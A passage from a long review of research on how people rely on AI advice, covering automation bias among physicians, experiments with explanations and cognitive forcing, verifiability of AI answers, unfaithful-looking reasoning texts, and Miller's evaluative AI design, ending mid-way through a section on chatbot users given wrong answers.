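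Language models have also become much better at diagnosis on their own. Medical Economics reported in 2026 that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of 302 of those cases. When the gap is that large, a doctor who gives the AI a quarter of the weight it deserves loses most of its benefit, but doctors are also less likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

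Expertise only partly protects against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
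| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm, because the correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. But the readers still seem to have relied on the AI far more than Agarwal's radiologists did. The study design may explain some of the difference. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and the readers saw a definite category, while Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability.

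Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into GPT-4o's suggestions for half of the physicians, and this group scored significantly lower. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Another trial, listed by DecenTrialz in 2026, aims to test whether colour-coded confidence signals and a reminder of the AI's usual accuracy make physicians less likely to accept its mistakes.

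Doctors may copy less in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had received the chatbot's report. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor could still accept an occasional wrong diagnosis without leaving a pattern in the notes.

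Doctors might resist bad advice better if they recorded their own judgment first. The most direct evidence comes from a study of trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, which randomly assigned them to respond to a classroom problem either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who answered first were less susceptible to misleading advice. The researchers warn that people may also become committed to their first answer and reject good advice.

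In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians listed possible diagnoses and then used AMIE, Google's diagnostic model. They tended to stick to their original lists, which may be one reason they did worse with AMIE's help than AMIE did alone.

The order can also affect the AI. In Everett's trial, the AI was instructed to reason independently, but it often repeated the clinician's ideas when the clinician went first. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first and 3 per cent when the AI did. A clinician who took this agreement as independent confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice. Hiding the clinician's answer from the AI until it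 had finished would prevent this and still let the clinician write down their answer first.

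## Experiments that add explanations to AI advice

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had to decide how much weight to give a number that came without an explanation. Seeing the reasons for an output might help people tell good advice from bad. In early experiments, people who received explanations often made better decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

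### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI did about as well as people. Participants recruited online classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions.

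Each group had about 100 people. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, either of the AI's answer alone or of its top two answers. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that one of the researchers prepared, because the team could not find a system at the time that wrote reasonable ones.

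On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the AI also explained its answer. In all three tasks, people and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations added no measurable benefit. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

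With the book reviews, by contrast, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned the correct answer after every review, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be wary of the AI's advice.

The researchers also tried a version that gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. Even when they doubted the AI's answer, they still had to work out the right one.

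Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence score. The experiment therefore shows that explanations added little to that score, but not whether they would help people who don't see one.

### Making people think first

Perhaps people were not reading the explanations carefully. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

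The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for flavour and carbohydrates, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table covers only the first part of the task, picking the ingredient to remove.

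| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all the meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The designs made almost no difference to the score across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for people who saw the explanation at once. Some of the reduction in over-reliance therefore seems to have been offset by more under-reliance.

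None of the three designs clearly beat the others, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than simply waiting. Everyone who had an AI also received an explanation. The forcing designs may have made people examine the explanation more closely, or may just have given them time to look at the meal.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between reducing over-reliance and pleasing users, though the evidence for it is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system could have been due to chance. There was clearer evidence that individuals who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by its user ratings might choose one that encourages over-reliance.

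The researchers also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait chose the best possible replacement 2 per cent of the time without forcing and 11 per cent with it. The others improved only from 3 to 6 per cent, which could have been chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount.

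More recent tests with language models have had similar results. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), which summarises earlier work, highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduces over-reliance. But these methods often take extra time and do not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the gain from a right answer.

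If a correct answer earns 50 cents and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who accepts every suggestion earns 40 cents per question on average, and someone who checks perfectly earns 50. Checking is worthwhile only if the person would accept less than 10 cents for the effort. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking adds only a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother. An explanation can change this decision by making the answer easier to check.

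The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the path made no difference to over-reliance. People could solve these mazes easily, so the path saved them little effort. In 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance. The researchers had also expected a reduction in 25 by 25 mazes, but found none.

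The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves, were no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

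This account also fits the earlier results. Judging a beer review from its highlighted words takes about as much effort as reading the review, so the highlighting saves little effort. Waiting 30 seconds for a suggestion makes quick acceptance less attractive because the wait uses up the time that accepting would have saved.

However, the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every AI mistake was visible as a line through a wall and participants needed no special knowledge to recognise it. A wrong medical diagnosis, by contrast, may come with an explanation that looks sound.

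### Answers that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A maze is a good example because finding a path is slow but checking one is quick.

Most explanations do not let the reader check the AI's answer easily. Suppose an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and the reader can discover this only by reading the rest. If the AI is instead asked where Einstein was born and highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance.

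An explanation can also let people confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. If the AI's path goes through a wall, its reasoning is wrong, but a different path might still reach the same exit. Whether people can verify an answer also depends on the question. If they had to find the nearest of three exits, a valid path to one would not show whether another was closer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they did not test this.

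Their evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. People and AI together did better than either alone in the five tasks where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, which include Bansal's reviews and LSAT questions, people and AI together did better than either alone both with and without explanations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations.

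The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations, after the results were published. A fairer test would be to decide which explanations allow verification before running the experiment. Five is also a small number of tasks, and three of them involved interactive explanations or mazes, which are unlike most of the others.

If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation can be useful without being faithful, that is, without accurately describing how the AI reached its answer. A correct proof helps a mathematician check a theorem even if the AI found the theorem some other way. A complete list of a model's weights would be faithful but useless to someone deciding on a single case. Faithfulness still matters for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model or predicting how it will behave on new cases.

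Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges people by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. If the AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and over-reliance in the other, even though nobody could have told the cases apart. They would rather judge people by whether they followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than them.

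Fok and Weld's standard is a fairer way to judge a single decision, but it can miss a pattern across many decisions. A gardener who always followed the more accurate app would meet it, even though her relative self-reliance would be zero.

### Two ways to explain an X-ray

Physicians can check an explanation against far more knowledge than online participants can. In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. The group included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. They looked at each X-ray, then saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. This diagnosis was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

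One factor in the experiment was the type of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with the patient's.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
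| Average time spent on correct advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

The box helped physicians when the advice was right, but when the advice was wrong, the difference was small and could easily have been chance. Physicians who saw the box also followed the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that the box made the advice more convincing rather than easier to check. It had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt, so asking them would not have revealed its effect.

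The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none. It also cannot show how much of the physicians' poor performance when given wrong advice came from following that advice, because some of those physicians would have missed the diagnosis anyway. An earlier study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did compare X-rays with and without annotations, and found the benefit described in its title. But all the advice in that study was correct, so it could not show whether annotations also make wrong advice more convincing.

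*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of medical imaging, separated the quality of the AI's explanations from the quality of its advice. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice, whether good or bad. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was correct, the explanation misled people into agreeing. This mismatch can occur when an AI describes a shadow on the lung accurately but names the wrong disease. People also did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors.

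### Averages over many experiments

Single experiments differ in so many ways that researchers also combine them in meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results.

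Both express differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores typically vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever was better, people or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

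AI usually helps people, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two would do alone. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The larger loss in 2026 may not reflect a real change, because the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap and the later one rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. The other experiments never tested the AI alone.

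In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bansal's results. If the AI is usually better than the person, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores even if it doesn't help them spot its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They do report such a link for dividing a task so that people and AI handle different parts.

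These links are also only correlations. Experiments with explanations may have used better models or easier tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. The AI agents may have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and used a second AI from a different family of models to check more.

### Language models, explanations and sources

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these explanations affect people who can't easily judge the answers themselves. In the study, 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta, which was right half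 of the time. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and varied whether they came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

The first two columns of figures in the table are the results. The last two are calculated from those results, for the original Theta and for a version that is right 90 per cent of the time, assuming people would respond to both versions' answers in the same way.

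| Shown with the answer | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Overall, Theta right 50% of the time | Overall, Theta right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, as in Bansal's experiment. Sources alone made people more likely to accept a right answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. Sources alone were the best option for a model that is wrong half of the time. A more accurate model would do better with both explanations and sources, because people would lose more by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its few wrong ones.

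Explanations also reduced curiosity. Among people who saw a wrong answer, about two-thirds wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question when the answer came without an explanation or sources, compared with 28 per cent when it came with an explanation. This fits Weick's point about plausibility.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may arise because more careful people were more likely to do so. Even those who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were real and generally accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

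Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it did not. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. However, the contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. If a model contradicted itself less often, its users would also have fewer of these clues that an answer is wrong.

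Studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether explanations from language models help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated a situation in which people could not check the solution. People were more likely to accept the model's answers, right or wrong, when they were shown its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had a much more encouraging result with LSAT questions.

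| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions, so people who saw the language model's explanations scored more than 12 points higher than the AI. They improved both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which neither Bansal's explanations nor cognitive forcing achieved. But the groups seem to have been small, since the reported statistics imply fewer than 100 people in all.

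Verifiability could explain the disagreement. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument, whereas participants in the false-trust study could not check anything. But Fok and Weld had listed Bansal's LSAT explanations among those that do not allow verification. Either the newer explanations were easier to check, perhaps because they gave more of the logic, or the theory is flexible enough to fit both results. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, which is whether people can find the step where the reasoning went wrong.

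### What people see in a reasoning text

Many language models now write out a long series of reasoning steps before they answer. This text reads like someone thinking aloud, with pauses, doubts and changes of direction. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps affected what the model wrote later.

One study used the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school maths problems. To test whether one sentence affected a later one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else up to the later one, and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. They then showed readers the text with four sentences marked, only one of which had this effect, and asked them to pick it. As a hint, readers also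 saw how the later sentence would begin if the influential one were missing.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct answer was that this sentence depends on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though a reader might expect it to depend on the earlier sentence that repeats the problem's details. Without the remark, the model began writing about what to find first.

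The 80 readers, all native English speakers with degrees, were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best reader scored 48 per cent. Taking longer did not help, and neither did a scientific background or frequent use of AI. At least half of the readers chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, but that answer was correct on only about 40 per cent of those questions. Readers scored 38 per cent with DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent, below chance, with Qwen-3.

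Some of the failure may be due to how the test defines influence. Deleting the sentence about 60-metre sprints probably changed little because the model could still read the distance in the original problem, so the information may have mattered a great deal even if that sentence wasn't necessary. The test also measured effects on what the model wrote next, such as a change in the order of the steps, rather than effects on the final answer. Both models solved all of these problems correctly.

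The results are therefore a reason not to treat a reasoning text as a record of how the model works. The text may still help people check an answer. Someone who reads that three sprints of 60 metres make 180 metres can confirm the arithmetic without knowing which earlier sentence led to it.

However, some users do believe that an AI's explanations describe how it reached its answers. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many of them believed its explanations did this at least to some extent. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

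Understanding how a model works should also make it easier to predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 per cent.

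## Decision support that weighs evidence for the user's own hypotheses

Most of the explanations in those experiments defended an answer that the AI had already given. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Tim Miller (2023) proposed that for many important decisions, the AI should instead show people the evidence for and against the hypotheses they are considering and leave the decision to them, without recommending an answer. He called this design evaluative AI.

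Miller compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence about software, since people may like the idea of Prudence more than the extra work her approach requires of them.

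### Starting from the symptoms

The main argument for the design is that it follows the order in which people decide. A doctor who sees an odd symptom thinks of a few conditions that could cause it, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the one that fits best. A system that recommends and then explains puts the answer first. The doctor then has to make sense of both the symptom and the AI's output, and the explanation mainly helps them understand the output.

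| | Recommendation, then explanation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | The AI's diagnosis | The patient's symptoms |
| Hypotheses | Possible reasons for the AI's output | Possible conditions |
| Evidence | Information about the model | Evidence for and against each condition |
| What the doctor judges | Why the AI gave this diagnosis | How likely each condition is |

Cognitive forcing can put people's own judgment back ahead of the AI's recommendation by making them answer first. Miller objects that the system still explains only its own recommendation, so a doctor who favours another diagnosis learns why the AI ranked it lower but not what evidence supports it. People don't always start from the recommendation, however. The chest radiologists at Urbanside read each scan before they opened the AI's results, and then used the areas it had circled as leads.

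The design applies Klein's data/frame theory, with evidence as the data and hypotheses as the frames. Klein found that experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options, then examine these one by one. An evaluative system supports both steps by filtering out unlikely options and supplying evidence about the rest.

Miller also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by J. W. Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An evaluative system should therefore let people start from a hunch, but also show them what counts against it.

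### Three functions that the user and the system share

Miller's proposal did not specify what should happen when the user thinks the system's evidence is wrong. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) divides sensemaking into three functions and lets both the user and the system contribute to each. The paper's prototype helps dermatologists diagnose skin cancer from magnified photographs.

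| Function | What the system does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting evidence | Lists features of the skin and highlights where it found them | Correct a feature, or mark a suspicious area and ask what it might be |
| Retrieving hypotheses | Suggests diagnoses that fit the current evidence | Add a diagnosis or exclude one |
| Scoring hypotheses against evidence | Shows which features count for and against each diagnosis | Remove a feature, or move it from one side to the other |

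Each hypothesis gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence. If no hypothesis reaches a chosen threshold, the user and the system look for more evidence, consider more hypotheses, or both, and then score again until one does. A low threshold would let them stop at the first plausible story, which is the danger Maitlis describes.

Users can revise the evidence because the prototype uses a concept bottleneck model, which first identifies named features, such as streaks, and then predicts the diagnosis from them. When a user corrects a feature, the suggested diagnoses change too. A network that predicts a diagnosis directly from the photograph has no named features for users to correct.

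### One diagnosis in two designs

Suppose a dermatologist is examining a dark patch that is in fact an early melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI correctly detects a regular network of pigment, which suggests a harmless mole, but misses some streaks at the edge, which suggest melanoma. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

An ordinary recommender displays "harmless mole" and highlights the pigment network. The network is there and does suggest a harmless mole, so checking the explanation won't reveal that the diagnosis is wrong. The dermatologist has to notice the streaks without help. If she does, she can reject the diagnosis, but the system can't show her how much the streaks should worry her.

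The evaluative system lists "no streaks" as unconfirmed evidence. She can catch the error by comparing the list of evidence with the photograph. If she doesn't, she can still ask about melanoma, which the system left off its list of likely diagnoses. "No streaks" then appears as evidence against melanoma, which gives her a reason to look at the edge.

She finds the streaks and corrects the entry. Suppose the system uses weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The skin cancer tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses this measure. With logarithms to base 2, each point in favour of a diagnosis doubles its odds and each point against it halves them.

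| Evidence about melanoma | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pigment network | −1 | −1 |
| Streaks at the edge | Absent: −1 | Present: +3 |
| Total | −2 | +2 |
| Chance of melanoma, starting from 10% | 3% | 31% |

The starting odds of melanoma are 1 to 9. The two points against it lower the odds to 1 to 36, and the two points in favour then raise them to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If the system lists every diagnosis above 5 per cent, melanoma now appears on the list. If she thinks a regular network is a poor reason to rule out an early melanoma, she can remove that point, which raises the chance to 47 per cent.

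A recommender that gave "no streaks" as one of its reasons would also offer her the first of these chances, but she could not correct the entry and see what changed. However, a system that accepts corrections also accepts mistaken ones. If the AI had found the streaks and she had dismissed them as hairs, melanoma would have dropped off the list, whereas a recommender's answer would still have conflicted with hers. Miller suggests a version that would keep this check, in which the user chooses an answer and the system intervenes only if it strongly disagrees.

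Simply adding up the weights can also count overlapping evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did with the AI's probability.

### Tests against recommendations

Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested their prototype with dermatologists when they described it. Experiments so far have tested simpler systems with members of the public. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, along with weights of evidence from an AI. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

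| | AI's answer and the evidence about it | The same evidence, with the answer hidden | Evidence about all three prices, with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The group with evidence about all three prices scored best, though someone who was always 50 per cent confident would have scored 0.25, slightly better than any group.

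The middle column helps separate the effects of two parts of the design. Hiding the answer accounts for nearly all the fall in agreement with wrong answers. Showing evidence about the other prices did not reduce this agreement further, but it prevented most of the rise in disagreement with right answers. People who saw evidence about only one price often ignored it because they could not tell which price it referred to.

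*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), the only one of the three comparisons that Miller did not co-write, found no such benefit. In Germany, 375 people read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the chance that each individual earned more than the median income. People in the evaluative group clicked one button to see evidence for a high income and another to see evidence against it.

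| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences could have been due to chance (p = .154), and four cases per person is very few. The experiment also tested only part of Miller's design, because with just two possible answers, the system had no unlikely options to filter out and users had few hypotheses to explore.

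The third comparison was about how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ clearly between the designs, but people with recommendations were more willing to say that a theme was present. The researchers measured this willingness as a threshold, where zero is neutral and higher numbers mean a person needs more evidence before saying yes.

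The baseline threshold was 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore other interpretations but also saw a recommendation, the threshold still fell by 0.21. When they could explore without seeing a recommendation, it fell by 0.09, which could have been chance.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias and warn that it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse innocent people. But the participants started out so cautious that recommendations moved them closer to neutral, which would be an improvement wherever a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The evidence that the two designs differ is also weak, because the drops of 0.19 and 0.09 each have a standard error of 0.06.

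### Effort, selective use and accurate AI

Evaluative AI may be too much work for people, though the extra time it takes seems to come from reading evidence and not from having to decide without a recommendation. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the evaluative design and 28.9 with a plain recommendation. Kornowicz found a gap of about 10 seconds, while Le and colleagues found no difference. These results are compatible, because the people who saw a recommendation in Le's experiment also had evidence to read. Kornowicz's evaluative group was also no slower than the group that saw a recommendation with evidence.

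When a decision-support tool presents evidence for each option, users have more to read as the number of options grows. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues built a chatbot that lists the pros and cons of each option (*An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*), and they acknowledge that its output can become overwhelming. In their test, 50 people read a post from an online discussion group and ten prepared exchanges with the chatbot, and 88 per cent then identified the post's topic correctly. Nobody did the task without the chatbot, so the test can't show whether it helped.

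Miller accepts that people will probably find the design more work, but intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Filtering out unlikely options should also leave people with less to consider than they would have with no system. The need for time would rule out the breast radiologists at Urbanside, who had less than three minutes per case.

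People may also use the evidence selectively. If they can choose which hypotheses to explore, they can easily preserve a frame by exploring only their favourite. In Kornowicz's evaluative group, 57 of the 91 people opened the evidence on both sides in every case, and the other 34 skipped some of it. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, but expects them to engage more when they are in control and the system follows their own way of thinking. Kornowicz's results give little support to this expectation. A designer could show both sides automatically, but users would then have less control.

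Reading all the evidence doesn't help if it is misleading. In a follow-up study by Le and colleagues, the evidence for one house favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Withholding the recommendation made no difference for this house because the evidence supported the same wrong answer.

The hardest objection is that when an AI is far more accurate than its users, they would often do best to follow it. None of the three comparisons tested this, but Le's figures give a rough estimate, assuming people would respond to a better AI in the same way. If the AI were right about 90 per cent of the houses, people who saw its answer would be right at least 74 per cent of the time, even if they never corrected its mistakes. People who saw evidence about all three prices would be right at most 73 per cent of the time, even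 if they chose the correct price whenever their choice differed from the AI's wrong answer.

Miller acknowledges that recommendations may be better for some purposes, such as making large numbers of decisions, and reserves evaluative AI for cases where a person has to answer for the outcome. Accountability is a reason to let that person understand and control the decision, but it doesn't make the decision more accurate, and a patient might prefer the more accurate decision.

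Ranking the hypotheses would give users more of the benefit of an accurate AI. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose ranking them with a network of arguments in which each piece of evidence supports or attacks a hypothesis. Users could challenge any weight and see how the ranking changed. In one simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a drug that opens the airways at 0.31. Yin and colleagues describe such a ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision. But Miller warned in 2023 that displaying probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option, just as a recommendation does, and a ranking with a clear leader could have the same effect.

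## Chatbot users given wrong answers

Evaluative AI withholds an answer so that people will weigh the evidence themselves, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives one when asked. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people use such answers when some are wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted 9,593 reasoning problems, most of them with a chatbot they could use or ignore. The researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right.

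### A chatbot with hidden instructions

The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example of the same kind, a coffee and a biscuit cost £5.50 together, and the coffee costs £5 more than the biscuit. The biscuit costs 25p. Many people first think it costs 50p, but then the coffee would cost £5.50 and the total would be £6.

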